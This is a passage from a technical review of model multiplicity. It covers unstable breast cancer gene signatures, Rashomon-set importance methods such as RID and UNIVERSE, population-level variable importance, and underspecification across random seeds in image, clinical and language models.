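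*A Tumor initiating cell-enriched prognostic signature for HER2+:ERα− breast cancer*, which defends a signature of its own, objects that the three unrelated signatures had low hazard ratios, between 1.8 and 2.4. (A hazard ratio of 2 means that patients in the high-risk group have the event at twice the rate of the others.) It also points out that Venet and colleagues counted associations in either direction, while a biological hypothesis predicts only one, and that they tested the unrelated signatures on a single group of patients. The paper estimates that requiring the predicted direction would halve the number of significant random signatures. If more than half are significant now, over a quarter still would be. The objection about the single group is stronger. *Significant random signatures reveals new biomarker for breast cancer* repeated the comparison with 48,000 random signatures and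 supported the original result, but used the same Dutch patients.

Results for pancreatic cancer suggest that breast cancer may be an extreme case. *A multi-gene signature predicts outcome in patients with pancreatic ductal adenocarcinoma* reports a test of more than five million signatures, each made up of 225 randomly chosen genes. Only 1,138 were significantly associated with outcome in each of three groups of patients, and none of these was significant in a fourth. Researchers have re-analysed breast cancer so often partly because it has large public data sets, and much of this work uses data from the same few hundred Dutch patients. The re-analyses show what happened to particular published claims, but not how common the problem is in other cancers or other sciences.

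### Different genes and the same biology

Defenders of the signatures replied that the genes on a list don't matter individually. If two lists contain different genes from the same biological processes, both could still reveal how the disease works. The Rotterdam group made this argument about its own list and the Amsterdam one.

To test it, researchers check for enrichment, meaning that a list contains more genes from some process than a random list of the same length would. Drier and Domany checked the 70-gene and 76-gene lists this way and found that cell proliferation was the only process both demonstrably shared. Doctors knew that proliferation was useful for prognosis long before anyone measured gene activity on chips.

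Earlier studies had reported much wider agreement, which Drier and Domany attribute mostly to statistical errors. One of these studies calculated the probability that a random list would contain *more* genes from a process than the signature did, instead of the usual probability of at least as many. The difference matters when the signature contains few genes from the process. The 70-gene list had 50 genes with known functions, and one of them belonged to a process called the RECK pathway, which has eight genes among the 11,342 on the chip. A random list has about a 3.5% chance of containing at least one of the eight, but only about a 0.05% chance of containing more than one. The study had tested 552 processes, so several results at the 3.5% level would be unsurprising even if the list had no biological meaning.

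The negative result also has limits. A list with only 50 usable genes could reflect several processes but contain too few genes from any one of them to pass a strict test. Drier and Domany think the full data from both studies probably do point to a few common processes. They criticize the claim that the short published lists already showed this.

### Better selection methods and complete searches

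*The Influence of Feature Selection Methods on Accuracy, Stability and Interpretability of Molecular Signatures* (Haury, Gestraud and Vert, 2011) compared gene selection methods on public breast cancer data and found that the choice of method strongly affected all three qualities in the title. Complex methods that evaluate genes in combination generally did no better than methods that evaluate each gene separately. Combining selections from many redraws of the data, the general idea behind stability selection, brought no overall improvement. The best results seemed to come from a simple t-test, which compares each gene's average activity in patients with good and poor outcomes. This is not very surprising, because complex methods must estimate how thousands of genes act together from a few hundred patients at most.

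A gene ranking can also be stable without being relevant to prognosis. *Revisiting AI Interpretability in Precision Oncology* examines a breast cancer data set that combines DNA, RNA and protein measurements. It recommends choosing the genes whose activity varies most between patients, partly because this gave the same ranking in every repeated analysis. But this ranking doesn't use the patients' outcomes, so it will always be identical on the same patients, whether or not the genes have anything to do with survival.

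Another approach is to search for all signatures that predict as well as possible and contain no redundant genes. Statnikov and Aliferis (2010) do this with their algorithm TIE* in *Analysis and Computational Dissection of Molecular Signature Multiplicity*. *Expanding the Understanding of Biases in Development of Clinical-Grade Molecular Signatures*, which applies TIE* to respiratory infections, explains that the algorithm builds on the Markov boundary, a smallest set of features that, once known, makes all the others uninformative about the outcome. If genes A and B carry exactly the same information and gene C adds something to either, then A and C form one such set, and B and C form another.

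The aim is to separate statistical multiplicity, which more patients would resolve, from structural multiplicity, which would remain with any number of patients. TIE*'s output is provably complete, but in practice any such algorithm must infer from a sample whether a gene adds information. With a hundred patients, a small real contribution is easy to miss, and two signatures may look equivalent only because the sample is too small to show a difference.

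### A useful test and an explanation of the disease

A signature can be clinically useful even if its genes are interchangeable. To show that it is useful, researchers have to test whether patients do as well or better when doctors follow it, as two large randomised trials did. In MINDACT, patients for whom the 70-gene test and the usual clinical criteria disagreed were randomly assigned to have one or the other determine whether they received chemotherapy. Patients with high clinical but low genomic risk who went without chemotherapy rarely developed distant metastases within five years. TAILORx randomly assigned women with intermediate Recurrence Scores to hormone therapy alone or with chemotherapy, and the two groups did about equally well overall.

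Neither trial required the genes to cause metastasis or tested whether they do. A gene may be more active only because the cell is dividing, in which case a drug that blocks it might not slow the tumour. To show that a gene helps to drive the disease, researchers would have to change its activity in cells or animals and observe the effect. In 2005, Ein-Dor and colleagues thought that a short list of genes could make a fairly reliable prognostic tool, but advised anyone looking for treatment targets to search the whole range of genes related to survival.

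Multiplicity can still matter to patients even when each test is sound. If two validated tests disagree about one patient in five, some patients' treatment may depend on which test their hospital buys. A trial that compares one test with the usual criteria can't show which test is right when the two disagree about a given patient.

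## Estimating importance for the data rather than for one model

The gene lists for breast cancer depended on which patients were studied, and equally accurate models can use different genes even for the same patients. A researcher reporting a gene's importance has to deal with both problems. Some methods combine the importance values of many good models. Others define importance as a property of the population the data came from, without using any fitted model. These approaches can give very different values for the same feature, and statisticians disagree about which value scientists need.

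### Pooling importance over samples and models

Even a complete list of good models can mislead a researcher if the sample is unusual. In *The Rashomon Importance Distribution*, Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues (2023) drew 500 bootstrap samples from one set of 124 simulated cases and listed the good decision trees for each. This list, the Rashomon set, ranged from ten trees to more than 10,000. They measured a tree's reliance on a feature as its loss after scrambling that feature minus its loss before, so 0 means no reliance. For one feature, reliance ranged from −0.1 to 0.33 across the good trees in one sample, so some of them didn't depend on it. In another sample it ranged from 0.33 to 0.36, so every good tree depended on it.

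Their method, the Rashomon Importance Distribution (RID), combines the samples as follows:

1. Draw a bootstrap sample from the data.
2. Find the Rashomon set for that sample.
3. Calculate the feature's importance in every model in the set, and record the share of models in which it is at most k.
4. Repeat for many samples and average the shares.

Doing this for every value of k gives a full distribution of importance, which the researcher can summarize with a median or a range. Each sample counts equally, however many good models it has. A model that is good in many samples therefore counts more than one that is good in only a few.

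With 738 samples, there is a 95% probability that the average share at any given k is within 0.05 of the value from infinitely many samples. This stability guarantee doesn't cover the difference between the data and the population.

A separate theorem connects RID to the process that generated the data. It assumes that good models with losses close to those of the true process also have importance values close to those of the true process. Donnelly and colleagues show that this assumption holds for some linear and additive models. It fails if a feature has an exact copy, because a model can rely on the copy instead of the original and have the same loss.

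In simulations with four known processes, RID and four simpler methods all separated every relevant feature from the irrelevant ones. The harder test was to predict importance in new data. Donnelly and colleagues calculated an interval for each feature from one training set, then drew 500 new data sets and measured how much the true process relied on the feature in each. RID's intervals contained 95% of these values, while every other method missed nearly all of them for at least one feature. RID's intervals also overlapped more from one data set to the next. On noisy data, the median overlap was 0.69 of the two intervals' combined length, compared with less than 0.55 for model class reliance. None of the four processes included near-copies, which cause much of the trouble in real data.

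### A gene linked to HIV

Donnelly and colleagues then used RID to look for genes associated with high HIV activity in infected cells. They selected 14,614 cells from a dataset of 74,031 cells from two donors, half with high activity and half with low, and kept the 100 measurements that individually best separated the two groups. The gene LINC00486 ranked first, with a reliance above zero in 78.4% of the pooled distribution. No earlier study had connected it with HIV, but it can activate NF-κB, which helps regulate the virus. Three other genes that RID identified already had known links to HIV.

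Good trees often use LINC00486, but they can usually be built without it. The gene had no positive reliance in the other 21.6% of the distribution, and the range of reliance included zero in 96.2% of the bootstrap samples. These figures are inconsistent with the group's description of the result as strong evidence that the gene is "necessary for good models". The bootstrap also resamples cells rather than donors, so it can't show whether the result would hold for a third donor. RID is more convincing here as a way to choose which genes to test next, which matters because such experiments cost tens of thousands of dollars per donor.

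The percentage also depends on which other genes are in the data. As in stability selection, two genes that are near-copies of each other can split the score and both rank below a weaker gene. For trees, the percentage also depends on how the program counts them. With TreeFARMS, a feature can score higher merely because the trees that use it can be arranged in more ways.

### Rankings that every good model shares

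Most models can also agree on a ranking that has no basis in the data-generating process. In *Partial Order in Chaos*, Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021) trained five neural networks on simulated data in which features x1 and x2 affect the outcome in exactly the same way. They then compared the networks' attributions for a case where x1 and x2 had the same value, so neither should rank above the other. Four networks ranked x2 first, while the fifth, which had the second-lowest error, ranked x1 first. The average attribution across the five networks was 4.65 for x2 and only 3.90 for x1.

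Laberge and colleagues therefore rank one feature above another only if every good model ranks them that way. The result is a partial order, in which some pairs of features are unranked. In the example, x1 and x2 both rank above x3 but are not ranked against each other. An irrelevant fourth feature is left out because it raised the prediction in some networks and lowered it in others.

Five networks are only a small sample of the good models. For some model classes, Laberge and colleagues can check far more by searching for the good model that most favours the lower-ranked feature. If that model keeps the order, every other good model does too. For additive models with squared error, the Rashomon set is an ellipsoid and a formula gives the answer. For random forests, they train 1,000 trees and consider every forest made from at least m of them, with m large enough that all these forests stay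 within the tolerance. The lowest attribution that any such forest can give a feature is the average of the m lowest attributions among the individual trees. These forests are only part of the Rashomon set, so a good forest outside that part could still contradict a ranking the method reports.

They applied the method to COMPAS scores by comparing two men from Broward County. One was 22, African-American and had no prior convictions, and COMPAS gave him a 6 out of 10. The other was 54, white and had three priors, and he received a 3. The best kernel model attributed part of the gap to race. Among models with a loss at most 2% higher, all gave age the largest attribution, but some gave race the opposite sign. An accusation based on the best-fitting model alone would therefore have been premature. The results don't clear COMPAS of using race, though, because the models have only seven features,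 while COMPAS uses 137 factors.

A consensus ranking never contradicts the ranking from an average of good models, since an average can't reverse an order on which all its members agree. But a single unusual model that disagrees is enough to remove a ranking from the consensus. Raising the tolerance can only remove rankings, so a high enough tolerance leaves almost none. Laberge and colleagues suggest plotting how many statements remain at each tolerance and choosing a point where a small increase would remove few more. For a model of house prices between $50,000 and $500,000, they chose an extra error of $200. Choosing the tolerance this way makes the explanation less sensitive to its exact value, but it doesn't test whether the data can distinguish the models inside the tolerance from those outside it.

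### The best prediction with and without a feature

Williamson, Gilbert and colleagues (2020), in *A general framework for inference on algorithm-agnostic variable importance*, avoid the choice among good models by defining importance through the best possible prediction:

importance of a feature = V(best prediction from all features) − V(best prediction without that feature)

V measures how well a prediction works in the whole population. It can be accuracy or R², the share of the outcome's variance that the prediction explains. The best prediction can be almost any function, so the definition doesn't depend on whether the analyst uses trees or neural networks. Williamson and colleagues argue that importance within one algorithm can mislead, because a highly predictive feature will look unimportant if that algorithm makes little use of it.

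In the earlier example, x1 and x2 are correlated at 0.99, and only x1 produces y. The best prediction is x1, with a loss of 1. If the features are normally distributed, the best prediction without x1 is 0.99·x2, with a loss of about 1.02. Since y has a variance of 2, R² falls only from 0.50 to 0.49, so the importance of x1 is 0.01. The importance of x2 is exactly 0. Removing both features lowers R² to 0, so the pair has an importance of 0.50. The definition works equally well for groups, but the analyst has to know which features belong together.

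The choice of V can determine whether a feature has any importance. *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* gives an example with three yes-or-no features, each as random as a coin toss. A hidden fourth coin determines whether the outcome records that X1 differs from X2 or that X1 differs from X3. The best possible accuracy is 75%, with all three features or without either X2 or X3, so each of these two has zero importance even though the process uses both. With R², however, each has an importance of 0.25. When X2 and X3 are equal, the features determine the outcome, and when they differ, the outcome is a coin toss. A model that predicts probabilities can use this information to improve its R², but it cannot improve its accuracy this way.

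To estimate importance, the analyst fits one flexible model to all the features and another without the feature of interest, then compares how well they predict. Different good models give nearly the same estimate because predictive quality changes very little close to its maximum. With squared error, a fitted function that typically differs from the best one by 0.1 adds 0.01 to the loss. If that difference shrinks faster than n^(−1/4) as the number of cases n grows, its effect on the loss shrinks faster than 1/√n, the rate at which sampling error shrinks. In large samples, sampling error is therefore much larger than the error from imperfect fitting, and Williamson and colleagues can construct valid confidence intervals for features whose importance is above zero. They provide a separate test of whether a feature has zero importance.

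That rate is plausible with a dozen features and many thousands of cases, but not with 5,000 genes and 78 patients. Small values are also hard to detect. In the two-feature example, even an analyst who knew both best predictions would need about 800 test cases for the 0.02 difference in loss to be twice its standard error. Recent work still builds on the framework. *Controlling the False Discovery Rate via Model-Agnostic Importance Measures* (2026) adapts the framework's proofs to limit the share of irrelevant features among those selected, and *Variable Importance Identification Through Lazy Training for Binary Classification* (2026) applies the framework to yes-or-no outcomes.

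### Which quantity to estimate

The same example shows how much the definitions differ. The table gives the increase in squared error for each feature, assuming unlimited data, so none of the differences come from sampling error.

| Definition of importance | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the feature out and use the best remaining prediction | 0.02 | 0 |
| Scramble the feature in the best prediction | 2.0 | 0 |
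| Scramble it in every linear model within 2% of the best: lowest to highest | 0 to 8.0 | 0 to 2.0 |
| Scramble it in every linear model within 2% of the best: average | 2.5 | 0.5 |

If we define importance through the population, the first row has one correct answer, and multiplicity is only estimation error around it. As the sample grows, the estimates approach 0.02 and 0. Pooling over good models doesn't converge to these values if the tolerance stays fixed. The average in the last row, which treats all the good models alike as RID does, gives x2 an importance of 0.5 however much data the researcher collects. The researcher would have to reduce the tolerance as the sample grows to bring that importance down to zero.

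Rudin and colleagues emphasise a different danger, that researchers with identical data will reach different conclusions because each studied a different model. Nobody has the best possible predictor, and the models that hospitals, banks and courts use may work very differently from it. An auditor who wants to know whether a secret model could depend heavily on x1 learns little from an importance of 0.02, because 2·x1 − x2 relies very heavily on x1 and is almost as accurate as the best model. Donnelly and colleagues also object that a real cause can appear worthless when correlated features can replace it.

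The two quantities are connected, so the disagreement is smaller than it seems. If the model class is unrestricted and V is based on the loss, a feature's population importance is the smallest tolerance at which the Rashomon set includes a model that ignores the feature. Population importance therefore gives information about the lower end of the range of reliance but none about the upper end. It suits a clinic that wants to know whether it can stop measuring an expensive protein. An auditor needs the upper end, so must study the good models. A scientist looking for the cause of y can't rely on either number, since x1 has almost no population importance and a good model can rely substantially on x2.

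### Features nobody measured

All of these definitions depend on which features are in the data. The percentage of a borrower's accounts that carry a balance seems important when it is the only feature in the FICO credit data. Once the analyst adds other features, the interval for its importance includes zero. A feature that is still missing, such as income, could change the result again.

In *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness*, Jon Donnelly, Srikar Katta and colleagues present UNIVERSE, a method that uses the Rashomon set. It aims to find how much the true prediction rule relies on a feature, even if that rule also uses features nobody measured. Suppose the right rule for predicting default differs between borrowers with high and low incomes, but the data don't include income. Each income group then has its own rule, which uses only the measured features. If both rules predict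 reasonably well for all borrowers together, both belong to a sufficiently large Rashomon set, even though the analyst doesn't know which rule applies to whom.

The analyst has to supply a limit, ε_unobs, on how high the loss of any of these hidden rules can be across the whole population. UNIVERSE then keeps every model whose loss on the sample, including any penalty for size, is at most:

ε_unobs + ε_n + λ_sup, where ε_n = R · √( ln(C/δ) / 2n )

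Here R is the difference between the highest and lowest possible loss, C is an upper limit on the number of models in the population's Rashomon set, δ is the accepted chance of error and n is the number of cases. The term ε_n allows for sampling error. With 10,000 cases, a million good trees and δ at 10%, it adds 2.8 percentage points to the allowed misclassification rate. The last term, λ_sup, is the largest size penalty any model can receive. Without it, the program could discard a hidden rule just for having too many leaves.

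UNIVERSE finds the lowest and highest reliance in this enlarged set, then widens the interval between them by two margins. The first covers sampling error in measuring reliance. The second, τ, which the analyst also has to supply, allows for a rule relying on a feature to a different degree in its own group than in everyone else. If both numbers the analyst supplies are large enough and the model class contains all the hidden rules, the interval contains the true importance with at least the chosen probability.

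Donnelly, Katta and colleagues tested the guarantee on four data sets: COMPAS, FICO, student dropouts and wine quality. They replaced the real outcomes with the predictions of two different decision trees, one for each half of the cases, and hid which half each case belonged to. The intervals contained the true importance at least 80% of the time, as intended, with samples of 100 to 500,000 cases. The share fell to 76% on COMPAS without the margin τ, even with 500,000 cases. Random forests also reached the target, but with wider intervals, because a more flexible class contains more varied good models.

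These tests confirm the mathematics under favourable conditions. The hidden rules belonged to the model class, and the researchers used the true values of ε_unobs and τ, which they knew because they had created the outcomes. The tests therefore don't show how well the method works when an analyst has to guess those values.

For the real FICO outcomes, the group studied the external risk score, which banks often pay for. Every near-optimal tree relied on it, and the best tree misclassified 29% of borrowers. But once the group allowed hidden rules with an error of up to 32%, the interval included zero, even with τ set to zero. The analysis shows that the measured data can't rule out a feature that could replace the score, but it doesn't identify one or show that one exists. Donnelly, Katta and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that other features "could easily replace" the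 score.

The data can't determine ε_unobs, because it concerns features they don't include. If the analyst sets it too low, the interval can miss the true importance without warning, and if it is too high, the interval may include zero for every feature. Instead of choosing one value, the FICO analysis reports how large the limit must be before the conclusion fails, much as causal inference researchers test how strong a hidden influence would have to be to overturn a result. Readers can then judge whether 32% is realistic. If income divided borrowers into two equal groups, a rule for one group that was wrong for 27% of that group and 37% of the other would already reach it.

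## Retraining with a new random seed and testing under changed conditions

Researchers can't list all the good neural networks for a problem, so they usually sample them by training the same network many times. Often they change only the random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training, such as the starting weights and the order of the data. If the networks are equally accurate on held-out cases but behave differently elsewhere, the data and the training procedure did not determine that behaviour. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, a preprint that became a journal article in 2022, called this underspecification and looked for it as follows:

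1. Train a set of models that differ only in an arbitrary choice, usually the seed.
2. Confirm that they are about equally accurate on held-out cases from the same source as the training data.
3. Compare them on a stress test, an evaluation that checks for a particular weakness.

A stress test may measure accuracy separately for each subgroup, or use data from a new source, such as a different camera. It may also change one thing about an input and check whether the prediction changes as it should.

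Underspecification shows up as a wide spread between equally accurate models on a stress test, because some rely on a misleading signal and others avoid it. A poor average result isn't evidence of underspecification, since every accurate model may have the same fault. For example, doctors often draw ink around skin lesions they suspect are cancerous, and one published network relied heavily on the ink. If the doctors knew something that the photograph doesn't show, the most accurate model has to use the ink, and retraining will reproduce the fault with every seed. D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure.

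### Two epidemics with the same early case counts

The simplest example is a standard epidemic model that divides a population of N people into susceptible (S), infected (I) and recovered. The number of infected people changes at the rate:

dI/dt = β · (S/N) · I − I/D

Here β is the number of people each infected person infects per day when everyone else is susceptible, and D is the average number of days a person stays infectious. Early in an epidemic almost everyone is susceptible, so S/N is close to 1 and infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. Early case counts therefore determine this difference but not β or D separately.

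| β | D | Early growth per day | Infected after 20 days, starting from 10 | Share of population infected at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10 days | 0.2 | about 550 | 30% |
| 0.7 | 2 days | 0.2 | about 550 | 4.5% |

Infections peak when each infected person infects only one other on average, which happens when S/N falls to 1/(βD). If nearly everyone was susceptible at the start, the share of people infected at the peak is 1 − (1 + ln βD)/βD. In a city of a million people, the first epidemic peaks with about 300,000 people infected at once and the second with about 45,000.

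D'Amour and colleagues generated case counts from this model and fitted β and D to the early part. The forecast depended on the fitting algorithm's starting value for D. When they drew the starting values from a different distribution, the distribution of forecasts changed, so the share of runs that predict a large peak isn't the probability of a large peak. The data came from exactly the model they fitted, so a wrong model can't explain the disagreement between forecasts. Outside information can resolve it. For example, if doctors find that patients stay infectious for ten days, a growth rate of 0.2 implies that β is 0.3.

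### Interchangeable genetic variants

A polygenic score predicts a trait by adding up the small effects of many genetic variants. Many variants are strongly correlated, as in the *Arabidopsis* data, so analysts usually group them and keep one from each group. D'Amour's group built 1,000 scores for pressure inside the eye from UK Biobank data, changing which variant represented each group. The scores performed about equally well on British participants whose data had not been used for fitting.

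Performance varied much more on participants classed as non-British. The rank correlation between performance on the two test sets was only 0.135 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.20). The usual rule for choosing variants worked slightly better than random choice for the British participants but no better for the others. A likely reason is that variants that are near-copies of each other in one population are less closely correlated in another.

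The low correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because when 1,000 scores are nearly tied, their ranking is largely chance and can't predict much. The wide spread on the non-British test set is more convincing, since every score was tested on the same people.

### Image networks

For images, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard network at the time, on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network already trained on a much bigger collection. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs was 75.9% ± 0.11 for the ResNet-50 models and 86.2% ± 0.09 for the BiT models. The stress tests used distorted versions of these photographs and a separate set, ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects in unusual positions and settings.

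| Test images | ResNet-50: average accuracy (standard deviation) | BiT: average accuracy (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

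The spread in accuracy between ResNet-50 models was about 20 times as large on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. Accuracy on ordinary images didn't reliably predict which models would do better on the distorted images.

However, most of the accuracy loss was common to all seeds. Pixelation lowered the average ResNet-50's accuracy by about 56 percentage points, compared with a standard deviation of 2.4 points between seeds. The common loss could be structural, or there could be equally accurate networks that handle pixelation well but this training procedure never reaches. Retraining with new seeds can't distinguish between these explanations.

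### A hospital model that uses the time of day

One of the medical cases, a model that predicts acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead from hospital records, is more relevant to what a model depends on. D'Amour and colleagues trained 15 versions of it, using five seeds for each of three kinds of recurrent network, which read a patient's record step by step. The versions scored between 34.6 and 36.6 on a measure of predictive performance where higher is better.

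The group suspected that the model used hospital routine as well as physiology. Staff usually measure creatinine, which shows how well the kidneys work, in the morning, so a test at another time may mean a doctor is already worried. For the stress test, the group moved all the records to a different time of day and removed blood tests not directly relevant to diagnosing the injury. Performance fell, and the versions differed more from one another. Two networks that differed only in their seed changed their predictions to very different degrees and mostly reversed their decisions at different points in the patients' records.

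In a preliminary test, a version trained without the time of day predicted equally well on ordinary records. Good prediction therefore doesn't seem to require that feature, which suggests underspecification rather than a structural failure. But kidney function varies over the day, and the removed blood tests contain medical information. Some of the altered records may also contain combinations of values that never occur in a hospital, the same problem that Hooker and Mentch found with scrambled features.

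### How much of the spread is test noise

Models that are equally accurate in the population can score differently on a small test set. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, trained a network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images. The best and worst runs differed by 1.4 percentage points on the 10,000 test images. When Jordan split the test set in half, the quarter of runs that did best on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other, so almost all of their advantage on the first half was luck.

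For yes-or-no predictions, Jordan derived a formula for this noise. If all the models are equally good in the population, the variance of their test accuracy is about:

error rate / (2 × number of test cases)

With an error rate of 10% and 200 test cases, the standard deviation is 1.6 percentage points. The formula assumes calibration across runs. For example, among the cases that 30% of the runs call positive, it assumes that 30% really are positive.

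Test noise doesn't explain the whole effect. Jordan trained 1,000 ResNet-18 networks on ImageNet and estimated the standard deviation of their accuracy after removing the noise. It was 0.034 points for ordinary photographs and 0.257 for ImageNet-Sketch, which contains drawings of the same kinds of object. The first figure also supports the design's premise that different seeds can give almost equal accuracy, though they don't always do so. When Jordan fine-tuned the language model BERT-large on a small data set, the standard deviation was 2.08 points even without a change of conditions. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) also found large differences in ordinary accuracy between seeds on several language tasks.

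D'Amour and colleagues checked whether the differences between seeds were just noise. On ObjectNet, accuracy varied more between seeds than it would if errors fell at random, but on ordinary ImageNet it did not. Their evidence from photographs of skin conditions is weaker. They tested ten networks on four skin types, and the spread between networks was hard to explain by chance for only one skin type (p = 0.03). With four tests, one such result isn't very surprising.

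### When ordinary accuracy predicts accuracy under changed conditions

Another objection is that more accurate models usually do better under changed conditions too. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) compared models ranging from nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks. Among 219 ImageNet models, ordinary accuracy explained 99.6% of the variation in accuracy on a newly collected version of the test set, after a transformation that makes the relationship linear. For satellite images from later years, the figure was 98.4% among 162 models.

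These results are compatible with underspecification because Miller's group compared models of very different accuracy, while D'Amour's group held accuracy almost constant. If accuracy on the new test set had a standard deviation of 15 points across all models but only 1 point among models with the same ordinary accuracy, ordinary accuracy would explain about 99.6% of the overall variation. Someone could then rely on the trend to choose between an old network and a much better one, but not between two seeds with the same ordinary accuracy.

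The trend also fails for some data. In Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from breast cancer patients, models have to detect tumours in images from a hospital that supplied no training data. Models with 95% ordinary accuracy scored between about 50%, no better than guessing, and 95% at the new hospital. Wide variation remained after Miller and colleagues averaged ten training runs of each model, so seeds weren't the only cause. Pretraining on ImageNet didn't make the results more predictable. Strong data augmentation, which trains a network on altered copies of the images, reduced the variation but didn't eliminate it.

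### Pretrained models since 2020

The image networks in these experiments are now old, and most newer systems start from a model already trained on a large general data set. This could reduce underspecification, because the extra data exclude some solutions. In the BiT experiment, accuracy under distortion was much higher, but the spread between seeds fell for pixelation and rose for altered contrast. All 30 BiT models also started from the same pretrained network, so the experiment couldn't measure the effect of a different pretraining run.

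D'Amour and colleagues pretrained BERT five times with different random seeds and fine-tuned each result 20 times. All 100 models performed about equally well at scoring how similar two sentences are. But the correlation between each model's gender associations for occupations and the actual share of women in those occupations ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, depending on both the pretraining seed and the fine-tuning seed.

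Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, applied the same idea to 278 small language models. They pretrained the models on artificial statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them, without giving the coordinates. The final pretraining losses were all within a 5% band. They then fine-tuned each model to calculate the angle between two lines, each connecting two cities. In each fine-tuning example, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere.

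On new examples of the same kind, the median model was right 89% of the time. On examples that mixed the two groups of cities, the models' best accuracy ranged from 7% to 50%. Fifteen models reached 30%, but only two of them were among the 27 with the lowest pretraining loss. Changing the fine-tuning seed usually mattered much less than changing the pretraining seed. Yang and Park attribute the differences to the representations the models formed in pretraining. The task is artificial and the models are tiny, so the size of the effect may not carry over to large language models.

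Studies of larger systems usually use only a few seeds. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) compared six runs of a speech recognition system built on a language model. Their word error rates were within 0.04 percentage points of each other on LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings, but spanned 8.57 points on Common Voice, a collection of recordings by volunteers. A measure of the gap between accents also varied a great deal across seeds, but nearly all of that variation disappeared after an adjustment for overall error. So a change in such a gap doesn't always mean that a model has begun to treat the groups differently.

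*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports the opposite pattern for a 35-billion-parameter language model fine-tuned three times to reason in Greek. Ordinary accuracy varied by 7.7 points, while all three versions always reasoned in Greek and wrote explanations of similar length. These runs don't meet the condition of equal accuracy. The evidence for stable behaviour is also weak, since the average length still ranged from 132 to 152 words.

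### Recent studies of clinical models

*On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* tested 1,500 pretrained networks on medical images. For each combination of data set and network type, it fine-tuned 50 versions that differed only in the starting weights of the last layer. Nearly all 50 versions in each combination were statistically tied. The share of images on which at least one version disagreed with the others ranged from 1.2% for one set of blood cell networks to 50% for one set of breast ultrasound networks.

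Larger networks reduced the disagreement when they were also more accurate. On breast ultrasound, replacing a network of 5.3 million parameters with one of 19.5 million raised accuracy from 84.7% to 89.1%, and the share of images on which all versions agreed rose by 12.8 percentage points. On blood cells, abdominal scans and X-rays, the larger network was hardly more accurate, and agreement barely changed.

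A statistical tie can hide real differences when the test set is small. Some of the ultrasound networks differed by as much as 16 points in accuracy and still counted as tied. These comparisons also used ordinary test images, so they show that patients can receive different predictions but not how the networks would behave at another hospital.

*Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare* (2026) describes the same problem in models that estimate a patient's risk. Models with similar overall performance can differ in how much one patient's estimate changes after retraining, and estimates from flexible models often change more. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) adds variation between seeds to an estimate of how often one medical imaging method is falsely claimed to beat another. If models trained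 with the same method but different seeds can differ significantly, a significant difference between one model from each of two methods isn't enough to show that one method is better.

*MVC-Bench* (2026) measured the calibration error of medical image-and-text models, meaning the mismatch between their stated confidence and their accuracy, with three seeds for each model. The standard deviation of this error across seeds was 2.49 for a version of MedCLIP and 1.45 for a version of MaPLe. But if the results are normally distributed, a 95% confidence interval for a standard deviation from three runs extends from about half the measured value to more than six times it. The ranking of these two models by stability could easily be due to chance.

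Hospitals often lack enough labelled images from a new scanner or patient group to run a stress test. *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026) uses a generative model to alter existing images so that they look as if they came from a different scanner or a patient of a different recorded sex. For chest X-rays and mammograms, the results matched real losses of accuracy better than tests with standard image distortions did. This makes stress tests easier to run, but they still cover only changes that the researcher thought to test and the generator can reproduce.

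### What other seeds cannot reveal

If two models trained with different seeds clearly behave differently, that is enough to show that training doesn't always produce the same behaviour. If they behave the same way, that is much weaker evidence that it does. When 10% of training runs would produce a different behaviour, there is a 73% chance that it won't appear in any of three runs, and a 35% chance that it won't appear in any of ten.

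More seeds don't help if the training procedure never reaches the other good models. In the earlier example with two features correlated at 0.99, the linear regression loss has a single minimum. If training converges, every seed gives the same coefficients and therefore the same reliance on x1. Yet models within 2% of the best loss have reliances on x1 from about 1 to 8.8. A researcher who judged the model by retraining it would conclude that its explanation was stable.

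A neural network's loss has many low points, but the optimiser may still favour some kinds of solution. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, note that different starting weights don't always produce substantially different models, so they train the models to differ. For each input, they calculate the direction of change that would most affect each model's prediction, then penalise pairs of models whose directions are similar. A second penalty keeps these directions close to the ways natural images vary. Without it, the models could satisfy the first penalty by differing only in how they respond to meaningless pixel changes.

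Teney and colleagues used this method to train three models to answer questions about photographs. The models usually gave the same answers but relied on different parts of the image. The search doesn't cover the whole Rashomon set either, so failing to find another model wouldn't show that none exists. The team also points out that, without further assumptions, researchers can't use ordinary held-out accuracy to identify which of these models will work best under new conditions. Researchers need other information, such as labelled cases from those conditions or knowledge of which features should matter.

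D'Amour and colleagues call their method conservative for a similar reason. They mostly changed the seed, but the optimiser, learning rate and data representation are also partly arbitrary choices, and changing them would probably reveal many more good models. Their stress tests also covered only a few kinds of behaviour. Across the 100 BERT models fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, results on different stress tests were mostly only weakly correlated, so a model that did well on one test could still do badly on another.

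## Retraining deep models used for discovery and comparing their attributions

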